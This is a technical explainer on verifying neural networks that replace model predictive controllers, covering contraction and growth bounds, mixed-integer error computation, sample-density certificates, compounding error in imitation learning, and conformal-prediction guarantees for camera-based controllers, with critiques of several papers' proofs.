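Model predictive control (MPC) handles safety limits and performance in the same calculation. After each reading, the controller uses a model of the plant to plan its commands for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. It picks the plan that minimizes a cost function while keeping every predicted state and command within the limits. It applies only the first command, then takes a new reading and plans again.

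The vat's original controller is a tiny example. Suppose it plans one minute ahead and minimises

(next x)² + 1.4·u²

without letting u become negative. Since next x = 1.2·x − u, the cost is lowest at u = 0.5·x if x is positive and at u = 0 otherwise. This is the same ReLU controller as before.

Longer plans with more limits rarely have a simple solution, and an optimiser may be too slow to compute each command in time. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, study a power converter that needs a new command 10,000 times a second from a cheap microcontroller. For a linear plant with quadratic costs, engineers can work out the solution in advance as a list of linear formulas, one for each region of states, but the number of regions grows rapidly as they add state variables and limits. A small network trained to imitate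 the optimiser computed each command in at most 27.5 microseconds.

### Comparing the controllers at the same state

The rocket's growth bound compares two commands given at two different states. One can instead follow only the new system and ask, at each state it reaches, what the original controller would have commanded there. Let yₖ be the new system's state and eₖ the difference between the two commands at yₖ. On a linear plant,

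yₖ₊₁ = A·yₖ + B·(K₁(yₖ) + eₖ) = F(yₖ) + B·eₖ,

where F(x) = A·x + B·K₁(x) is one step of the original loop. The new system is therefore the original loop with a small push at every step. Both controllers receive the same input, so epsilon-equivalence is enough to limit the push, and there is no need for L.

Suppose the original loop is contracting, so that one step of F brings any two states closer together by a factor ρ below 1. If the original system is at xₖ and the distance between the two systems is dₖ, subtracting xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ) gives

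dₖ₊₁ ≤ ρ·dₖ + ‖B‖·epsilon.

Both systems start from the same state, so

dₖ ≤ ‖B‖·epsilon·(1 + ρ + … + ρᵏ⁻¹) < ‖B‖·epsilon/(1 − ρ).

This is the same geometric series as in the growth bound, but ρ describes the plant and the original controller together. If the controller corrects deviations, ρ accounts for that.

Suppose the rocket's original controller sets the thrust to the speed minus two thirds of the height, and the replacement's thrust at any state is within 2 of the original's. The pair is conformant with L = 1 and epsilon = 2. For these values, the growth bound reaches about 30,000 after 100 steps, but if the model allows negative thrusts, the actual gap between the two descents never exceeds 3 in height or 4 in speed, however long they take. This still doesn't guarantee a good landing, because a replacement that always adds 2 to the thrust stops the rocket at height 3.

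This loop contracts by a factor of about 0.9993 per step when distance is measured along suitable combinations of height and speed. These combinations are needed because no weighted sum of the height and speed differences shrinks at every step. Two rockets at the same speed but different heights keep their height difference for the next step.

Both systems also have to stay where the contraction holds. The vat's factor of 0.7 applies only above the target temperature, because the controller can cool the vat but not heat it. The replacement u = ReLU(0.5·x + 0.1) never differs from the original by more than 0.1 on equal inputs, but from a start at 10 degrees it brings the vat just below the target in the tenth minute. From there the plant's own factor of 1.2 applies, so the deviation grows by a fifth every minute. Half an hour after the start, the vat is about 5 degrees too cold. The original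 controller never cools the vat below the target.

Input-to-state stability is a more general property than contraction towards every neighbouring path. A loop has it if, for any sequence of pushes of size at most E,

‖xₖ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(E),

where x is the distance from the target. The term β depends on the start and fades to zero over time. The term γ grows with E and is zero when there are no pushes. For the vat above its target, a suitable bound is 0.7ᵏ·x₀ + E/0.3.

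This property guarantees that the system ends up near its target, but the system may not follow its original path. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may always reach its goal, although a tiny push can decide which side it takes. A safety proof based on staying close to the original path would then fail. Predictive controllers avoid this problem if their plans leave enough room for the push, because the system then stays within its limits on whichever path it takes.

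### Finding the largest difference exactly

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn use mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both continuous variables and variables that must be 0 or 1, to compute the largest difference between a predictive controller and the network that replaces it. The program has one 0-or-1 variable for whether each ReLU neuron is on, and one for each inequality in the predictive controller's planning problem.

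For the vat, the slope of the cost at the best plan, 4.8·u − 2.4·x, equals a multiplier λ for the limit u ≥ 0. Both λ and u must be at least zero, and one of them must be zero. A 0-or-1 variable selects which one. If λ is zero, u = 0.5·x; if u is zero, x cannot be positive. The solver can therefore treat the optimiser and the network as parts of one problem and search for the state at which their commands differ most. That difference is the smallest valid epsilon, so the solver finds it without repeated queries.

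Schwan and colleagues applied this to the converter, which has two state variables, current and voltage, and takes a command between 0 and 1. They designed a tube MPC, which adds a correction that pulls the state back towards the planned path and keeps it within a tube around that path. This controller tolerates command errors of up to 0.1. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, trained on 5,000 samples, differed from it by at most 0.073. The network therefore keeps current and voltage within their limits and brings them into a small region around the target.

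An ordinary predictive controller has no proved tolerance, so they also developed a direct test. The cost of the best plan serves as a Lyapunov function, and the solver checks whether this cost falls at every step when the network chooses the command. The replacement for the converter's ordinary controller passed, although its largest error was 0.24, almost a quarter of the command range. That error occurs at zero current and 6.79 volts, close to the 7-volt limit. An error near the edge of the permitted states may do no harm if the cost still falls.

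But the argument for the direct test has a gap. The solver considers only states from which the network's command leads to a state where the optimiser can still find a plan. Schwan and colleagues conclude that the loop stays among the states the solver considers, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the network moves a plant from state 8 to state 5, which lowers the cost, but its command at 5 leads to a state where the optimiser can't find a plan. The solver would accept 8 and skip 5. One could close the gap by checking that the solver skips no state whose cost is below a chosen level. A falling cost would then keep the loop below that level.

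An earlier method based on slopes is much stricter than the direct test. Schwan and colleagues tried it on a cart-like system with two state variables, where the command sets the acceleration. To prove that the system converges exactly to its target, the method required the network's largest error to be below 0.001, which none of the networks achieved. The larger networks met its looser limit of 0.167 for proving input-to-state stability. The direct test succeeded even for some small networks that missed the 0.167 limit.

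Exact answers take a lot of computation. Schwan and colleagues tested networks with up to six hidden layers of 100 neurons, all smaller than the rocket controllers. Solving times ranged from around a second to roughly ten thousand times that. The time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a longer horizon adds more inequalities. For larger networks, the stability tests were faster than finding the largest error, even though their mathematical form is harder.

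### Choosing the error before training

One can also fix epsilon before designing the controller and the network. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) do this for nonlinear plants. They design a predictive controller that tolerates command errors up to epsilon, then train a network that stays within epsilon of it.

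Their certificate depends on how densely the training samples cover the states. Let the optimiser's command change by at most L_MPC per unit of distance, and the network's by at most L_NN. Suppose every state has a training sample within a distance δ, and the network's error at each sample is at most a small value ε_D. Going from any state to its nearest sample changes the optimiser's command by at most L_MPC·δ and the network's by at most L_NN·δ. The error at that state is therefore at most

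(L_MPC + L_NN)·δ + ε_D.

To guarantee an error of at most epsilon, the samples must be close enough that

δ ≤ (epsilon − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor whose state is four concentrations. The controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed, between 1 and 1.5 moles per litre. They chose ε = 0.05, a tenth of this range, and ε_D = 0.01. With slopes of 3.15 for the optimiser and 3.5 for the network, every state needed a sample within 0.006. This took 6,417,883 samples, each of which required solving the planning problem once.

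The trained network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. It computed a command in 0.59 milliseconds on average, about 35 times faster than the optimiser. In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps, neither controller broke a limit, and the network's largest error was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than epsilon. The largest error at the samples was 0.0014, so nearly all of the certified error comes from the possible change between samples.

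The number of samples grows quickly with the number of state variables. Adding a fifth concentration with the same range would multiply it by more than 60, and halving the distance between samples in the existing reactor would multiply it by 16. Samples can be further apart if the network's output changes less steeply with its input, so Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, trained a network to match the slopes of the optimiser's commands as well as the commands themselves. On an inverted pendulum, this lowered the network's slope limit and brought its behaviour closer to that of the original controller.

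The reactor's certificate is not yet a complete proof. The network's slope limit follows from its weights, but the optimiser's is estimated from 10,000 states, and the slope could be steeper between them. The optimiser's command can also change abruptly where a different constraint takes effect, so the nearest sample must lie in the same smooth region as the state being checked. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the spacing of the samples alone does not ensure this. Mixed-integer programming avoids both problems, but only works if it can represent the planning problem exactly, as it can with a linear plant and quadratic costs.

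### The growth inside the plan

The design has to leave room for the network's error. If a push moves the plant away from its planned path, the rest of the old plan starts from the wrong state and the difference can grow. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore shrink the permitted range for a state n steps ahead by

rₙ = b·epsilon·(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1)

on each side. Here, a is the most that one step of the plant can stretch a difference between two states under the same command, and b is the effect of a unit change in the command. This is the growth bound again, with a in place of the growth factor h.

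The formula leaves just enough room for the old plan to remain usable. After one step, the actual state is at most b·epsilon from the planned one. If the controller keeps the remaining commands, the difference n steps later is at most aⁿ·b·epsilon, which equals rₙ₊₁ − rₙ. The shifted plan therefore still satisfies the limits, and a simple controller near the target supplies the missing last command. So a usable plan exists at every step, a property called recursive feasibility, and the loop can run indefinitely.

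The series is less harmful here than in the rocket's growth bound because the controller replans from the measured state at every step, so the exponent stops at the horizon even if the system runs for years. It also helps that the factor a excludes the controller's slope. With the rocket's values, a = 1.001, b = 0.1 and epsilon = 2, the margin after 100 steps is only about 21.

But even a margin of 21 is too large for a controller that has to keep the speed between 0 and 40, because the margin applies at both ends. A plan of more than 96 steps would have no permitted speed in its last steps, and the rocket's descent takes at least 1,500 steps.

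The reactor has a similar problem. Its concentrations must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre, and its plan covers ten steps of half a minute. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated a = 1.11 and b = 0.05, and added 0.001 to each push to allow for outside disturbances. With these values, the formula gives the following ranges:

| Horizon | Width of the permitted range at the last restricted step |
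|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.301 |
| 15 steps | 0.189 |
| 20 steps | 0.001 |
| 21 steps | No permitted concentration |

The growth is partly an artefact of measuring only sizes, as in the rocket example, where the sign was lost. With a constant feed, the reactor settles by itself, so the effect of a push eventually fades. But a single step can stretch some differences by up to 11 per cent, and the formula applies that maximum at every step.

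In a second example, a drone moving vertically, Alsmeier and colleagues planned 30 steps ahead with a = 1.05 and epsilon = 3. The margins removed 31 per cent of the altitude range and 37 per cent of the speed range. The value 1.05 is larger than necessary, because the drone's equations give about 1.025 for the ordinary straight-line distance used in the paper. Using 1.025 would reduce the largest margin from 9.4 to about 6.4. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest that a tube controller could slow the growth further if its correction makes the error dynamics contract.

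The possible horizon grows only logarithmically as epsilon shrinks. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same series for an unstable plant with two state variables and a = 1.20. It allows an error of only 0.00026 in a command that ranges from −2 to 2. The margins are negligible over its horizon of five steps, but with the same values, a horizon of 49 steps would leave no permitted state. Reducing the allowed error a thousandfold would extend the possible horizon by only about 38 steps.

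The tiny error limit comes from the stability proof. Far from the target, each step must reduce the plan's cost function by more than the network's error can increase it. The state then reaches a small region around the target, where a linear controller takes over and brings it to the target. Without this switch, the proof shows only that the state stays bounded near the target.

Yu and colleagues check the network's error statistically instead of covering all states with samples. They trained a network with eight hidden layers on 6 million samples, then ran it from 100,000 random starting states. In about 91 per cent of the runs, the error stayed within the limit throughout. This implies, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that the guarantee covers at least 90.5 per cent of starting states. In another 500,000 runs, every trajectory reached the target without violating a constraint, so a run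 can succeed even if the guarantee does not cover it. The statistical check does not require knowing the controllers' slopes, but it may leave up to 9.5 per cent of starting states without a guarantee.

### A lander and its reference model

The methods so far rely on the original loop's stability and need the network's error to be small wherever the new system goes. The 2022 keep-close study mentioned earlier instead uses the network's error along the path of a trusted reference loop. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) develops this approach further and gives detailed results for an Apollo-type lander descending on Mars.

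The network has three hidden layers of 40 neurons and replaces the lander's classical guidance, which is nonlinear. The method needs a linear reference, so Zenati and Aouf fitted a linear model of the drag and designed a controller for it that behaves similarly to the classical one. They then bounded the gap between this reference and the lander with the network:

| Direction | Position | Velocity |
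|---|---|---|
| x | 9.88% | 1.19% |
| y | 19.92% | 2.44% |
| z (vertical) | 15.81% | 1.58% |

Each percentage in the table is an upper limit on the size of the gap over the whole trajectory, relative to the size of the reference's trajectory. Size is calculated by squaring the signal, adding it up over time and taking the square root. A large gap can therefore have a small size if it is brief. For example, a gap of 10 metres that lasts a hundredth of a second has size 1. The percentages therefore don't guarantee that the lander stays within, say, 9.88 per cent of the reference position at every moment. That guarantee would need the method's separate bound on the peak gap.

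In 100 simulated landings that began more than 8 kilometres away in x and about 4 kilometres in y, the lander came down up to 170 metres off target in x and 460 metres in y. Zenati and Aouf also plot one successful and one failed landing, and report that both stayed inside the predicted region. A proof that the network stays close to its reference is therefore useful for safety only if the permitted gap is small enough for the task.

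### When the exponential growth is real

A network trained on recorded runs usually has a small error at the states in those runs. Its reaction to other states can be badly wrong. Take a plant with next q = 0.9·q + u and an expert controller u = −0.4·q. If every recorded run starts at q = 0, the expert's command is always zero. A network that learns u = 0.2·q + 0.000001 is wrong by only a millionth on this data. But in operation,

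next q = 1.1·q + 0.000001,

so q reaches about 0.14 after 100 steps and about 1,900 after 200. The plant is stable without any control, and so is the expert's loop. The network makes the loop unstable because it reacts to a deviation in the wrong direction.

A uniform error bound excludes the network above, which is wrong by 0.6 at q = 1. If a replacement is within 0.01 of the expert for every q between −1 and 1, the expert's loop, whose factor is 0.5, keeps q within 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02 of zero. Another network could react in the same wrong direction very close to zero and still satisfy the bound, so small deviations might grow exponentially at first. If it kept reacting that way, its error would reach 0.01 at about q = 0.017, so its reaction would have to change before that point, and the growth would stop. An average error over the recorded states, however small, gives no weight to states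 that never occur in the recordings.

In this example, the learner could stay safe by never reacting to q, but this is not always possible. In the rocket result already mentioned, Simchowitz and colleagues assume that the plant alone and the expert's loop are both exponentially stable, meaning the effect of any push fades exponentially. The learner does not know the plant's equations. It must produce a smooth controller that depends on the current state and is either deterministic or adds random noise independent of the state.

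Under these conditions, the learned controller's error over H steps is at least exp(c·H) times the smallest error any method could achieve on the expert's data, for some positive constant c. This lower bound is for the worst problem in the family, so many practical problems may be easier. It applies to any learning method that uses only the recorded runs, including methods that do more than copy commands.

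The proof uses two plants, each with its own expert. The recorded runs do not give the learner enough information to tell the plants apart. Each expert stabilises its own plant but not the other. A controller that always outputs zero would be stable on both plants but would not imitate either expert. Simchowitz and colleagues show that any permitted controller that imitates well enough on the data makes at least one of the two loops unstable.

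They also simulated a system from this construction. It drifted far off course when controlled by a network trained to minimise the squared difference from the expert's commands. Random or zero commands caused larger errors at first, but the stable plant kept those errors from building up, and these commands eventually did better than every learned controller. A diffusion policy, which generates commands by gradually removing random noise, did better than the ordinary network, and improved further when it issued four or eight commands at a time without reading the state in between. A controller that doesn't react during those steps cannot amplify a deviation, so the plant has time to reduce it.

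Knowing the plant's equations also removes the obstacle in principle, although the computation may be impractical. Data that spreads out enough around the expert's usual path removes it too. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, with such data, simple copying limits the accumulated error even if the plant is unstable without control, as long as the expert stabilises it.

Such data are easier to collect from a predictive controller than from a human expert, because engineers can run the optimiser offline at any state they choose. The reactor's 6.4 million samples cover the whole region where Alsmeier and colleagues expect the controller to operate, including states that a normal run would never visit. This coverage is especially important for unstable plants. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the plant may be unstable, no method that uses only recorded runs can avoid exponential growth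 in the worst case, whatever type of controller it produces.

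## Camera-based controllers replaced by small ones for verification

Engineers can use a small network in place of the large controller during the proof and still run the plant with the large one. Xiang and Shao did this for a cruise controller. They could compute the largest possible difference between the two networks' outputs because both networks took the same few measurements as input. This computation no longer works when the large controller takes camera images as input.

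*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) studies controllers that read a 64 by 64 pixel image and a velocity, so they have more than 4,000 inputs. Bounding their commands for a set of states would require knowing which images the camera can produce from those states, and no formula describes that relationship. Letting every pixel vary freely would mostly add images that no camera would take. The small controllers that replace them read the plant's exact state, which is two or four numbers, and have two layers of 20 neurons. Merging the original and the replacement into one network would require the same missing formula, because one reads an image and the other a state. Geng and colleagues therefore measure the difference between the controllers in sample runs, which makes their guarantee statistical.

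### Building the stand-ins

The method has five steps:

1. Run the large controller in a test facility that records the true state along with each image. Train a small network to give the same command from the state alone.
2. Compute the reachable sets of the closed loop with the small controller.
3. Run both controllers from new random starts and derive a bound on how much they differ.
4. Widen the reachable sets by this bound and check whether the final set lies inside the goal.
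5. If the check fails for starts from which simulations succeed, retrain the small controllers or divide the starting states more finely.

The small controller should match the large one closely, but its output should also change only gradually as the state changes, because steep networks lead to wide reachable sets. Training therefore reduces both the mismatch between the controllers and the upper bound on the small network's slope. When these aims conflict, each update reduces the mismatch in a direction that leaves the slope bound roughly unchanged.

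One small network can rarely imitate the large controller everywhere, so Geng and colleagues divide the starting states into regions and train a separate small network for each. If a small network still differs too much from the large controller, they split its region in half along each dimension and require a closer match. If the match is good but the reachable sets are too wide, they require the small network to have a gentler slope.

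### Widening at every step or once

In the action-based version, the bound limits the difference between the two controllers' commands. At each step, the tool encloses the small controller in a polynomial plus an error range, as in direct verification, and adds the bound to the error range before it computes the next states. This widens the range of possible commands, and the extra width carries over into every later step.

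In the trajectory-based version, the bound limits the distance between the two loops' states at any moment of a run. The tool computes all the reachable sets for the small controller before widening each one by the bound, so the extra width doesn't affect the calculation of the next set.

Suppose a camera-based controller cools the vat, and the network u = 0.5·x replaces it for verification. In every run, the camera-based controller cools by 0.1 degrees too little in the first minute, 0.1 too much in the second and 0.1 too little in the third.

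| Minute | Real gap | Trajectory-based | Action-based, tracking how cooling depends on temperature | Action-based, combining ranges freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.559 |

The action-based version has to allow for an error in the same direction every minute. The trajectory-based version measures the error that remains after the errors partly cancel and the loop partly corrects them. If the plant amplifies errors, the measured distance includes that growth. The distance applies only to runs of the measured length, so a proof covering a longer period needs new runs.

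### A bound from sample runs

Both versions get their bound from conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how the differences are distributed. Suppose engineers pick nine starting states at random, run both loops from each and note the largest gap in each run. In order of size, the gaps are

0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.30.

For a guarantee of 80 per cent, they take the eighth value, 0.10. The gap for a tenth random start is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order. It exceeds 0.10 only if it takes one of the top two places, and the probability of that is 2 in 10.

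For k runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the value at position (k + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up. Geng and colleagues use 60 runs per region and α = 0.05, so they take the 58th value. A new start exceeds it with probability 3/61, or 4.9 per cent. At this α, fewer than 19 runs give no bound, because the position is past the end of the list. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent would require at least 999 runs in every region.

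Each value in the list summarises a whole run, so the failure probability applies to the run and does not add up over its steps. SimCert's guarantee, by contrast, applies to single inputs.

### Results on three systems

Geng and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a car that has to climb a hill and a pole balanced on a cart. The final state had to lie in a goal set after 30 steps for the pendulum, 60 for the car and 20 for the pole and cart. They divided the starting states into small cells and counted a cell as safe if ten random simulations from it all reached the goal. The table shows the percentage of safe cells that each method verified. The statistical baseline applies conformal prediction to the large controller, without a stand-in.

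| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical baseline | 65.6 | 46.9 | 67.0 |
| Trajectory-based, one small controller | 46.6 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Trajectory-based, several | 79.4 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Action-based, one small controller | 6.0 | 10.5 | 65.5 |
| Action-based, several | 40.5 | 26.6 | 72.4 |

The trajectory-based version verified more cells on every system. The difference was smallest on the cart-pole, which also had the shortest runs. This would be expected if the action-based error compounds during a run, but the systems also differ in other ways, so run length may not be the cause. Using several small controllers helped the action-based version most, because a single small controller could not match the large controller's commands closely enough.

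The action-based version made fewer mistakes. With several small controllers, 0.03 per cent of its "safe" verdicts were wrong for the pendulum, and none were wrong for the other two systems. For the trajectory-based version, the error rates were 0.15 per cent for the pendulum, 2.1 per cent for the mountain car and zero for the cart-pole. Both versions took about six hours per system.

### What 95 per cent refers to

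Conformal prediction covers one new start, drawn at random from the same distribution as the sample runs. *Bridging Dimensions* claims in its theorems that, with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the widened sets contain every state the large controller can reach. This stronger claim does not follow from coverage of a single random start. Suppose glare makes the camera-based controller go badly wrong from 1 per cent of the starts in a region. A sample of 60 runs contains at most two such starts about 98 per cent of the time. The 58th value then comes from an ordinary run, and the widened sets leave out the states reached because of the glare.

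The guarantee is also weak for any particular cell. For the pendulum, Geng and colleagues compute one bound for each square with sides of 0.25, then verify cells with sides of 0.01, so each square contains 625 cells. The bound may miss 5 per cent of the starts in a square. Those starts could completely fill 31 cells, and a "safe" verdict for any of those cells would then carry no guarantee.

The 95 per cent is an average over all the samples one might have drawn, so the coverage of any one bound also depends on luck in the sampling. With 60 runs, about 5 per cent of samples give a bound that covers less than 90 per cent of starts, so one would expect about three such bounds among the pendulum's 64 squares.

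A change in operating conditions can invalidate the guarantee. If the starting states that the bound misses become ten times as common in service as they were in the sample, a 5 per cent failure probability becomes 50 per cent. New lighting or a dirty lens can change the controller's commands from every starting state. Geng and colleagues tested noisy images by slightly shifting the state from which the simulator drew each picture. As the noise increased, the share of safe pendulum cells that the trajectory-based version verified fell from 79 to 53 per cent, but its "safe" verdicts remained reliable. The sample runs used to set the bound contained the same noise, so the test does not show what happens if noise appears only after the bound has been set.

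They suggest that a solver-based conformance check might replace the sampling. Such a check would still need a description of the camera that a solver can handle.

### Replacing the camera instead

A learned model of the camera can approximate how the image depends on the state. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the image-based controller in the proof and train a second network to generate the camera image from the state. Together, the two networks map the state to a command, so a verifier can analyse them like any other controller. Training penalises both pixel errors and any difference between the controller's commands for the generated and real images.

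Earlier image generators also took random numbers as input to make the pictures more varied. A verifier has to cover every value of those numbers, which widens the reachable sets. Removing the random numbers also brought the simulated loop closer to the real one. For the cart-pole, the 95 per cent bound on the distance between the two loops fell from 1.472 to 0.093.

The method adds this trajectory bound once, to the final reachable set, so that the result applies to the real camera. The table shows how this affects the percentage of successful cells verified.

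| System | Trajectory bound | Verified without the bound | Verified with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.022 | 96 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 0.049 | 93 | 65 |
| Cart-pole | 0.093 | 85 | 13 |

The study attributes the cart-pole's loss to the plant, which quickly amplifies small errors. The pole must end within 12 degrees (0.209 radians) of upright, and the bound uses up almost half of that margin on each side. Part of this loss looks avoidable, because the bound adds up the gaps in all the state variables and takes the largest total over 20 steps, while the goal concerns only the pole's angle at the last step. A conformal bound on the gap in that final angle alone, computed from the same runs, could never be larger and might be much smaller.

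A later version of the study certifies only the loop with the learned camera and leaves the transfer to the real camera for future work. In the certified loop, the two image networks cause on average between 67 and 78 per cent of the over-approximation, depending on the system, and the plant's equations cause the rest.

### Tighter errors inside the loop

Many systems first estimate the state from the image, then pass the estimate to a separate controller. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of this estimate and adds the bound at every step, as in the action-based version. It limits the compounding by using a separate bound for each region the plant passes through, so a large error in one region does not widen the sets everywhere. The search for good regions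 gives early steps more weight, because an early error has more time to grow.

On a mountain car with blurred images, using seven regions reduced the total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result with bounds that depend on the time step. But verification took 256 hours instead of 48, because when a set crosses a border between regions, the tool has to follow it separately for each bound. On a small racing car with a laser scanner, the total area of the sets shrank by only about 0.5 per cent, and the proved distance from the wall rose from 20 to 21 centimetres.

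A sample can include some changes in operating conditions from the start. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider robot arms whose cameras shift slightly over time. They draw a random camera position for each sample run and record how far the shift changes the robot's commands. The conformal bound they obtain covers new shifts if these follow the same distribution. They made the bound smaller, without harming the robot's performance, by training the part of the network after the image encoder to produce narrow output sets. The bound limits how much the commands differ for the same scene, but a robot with a shifted camera soon moves into different scenes. To find where the arm can end up, engineers would still have to add the bound at every step of a closed-loop analysis.
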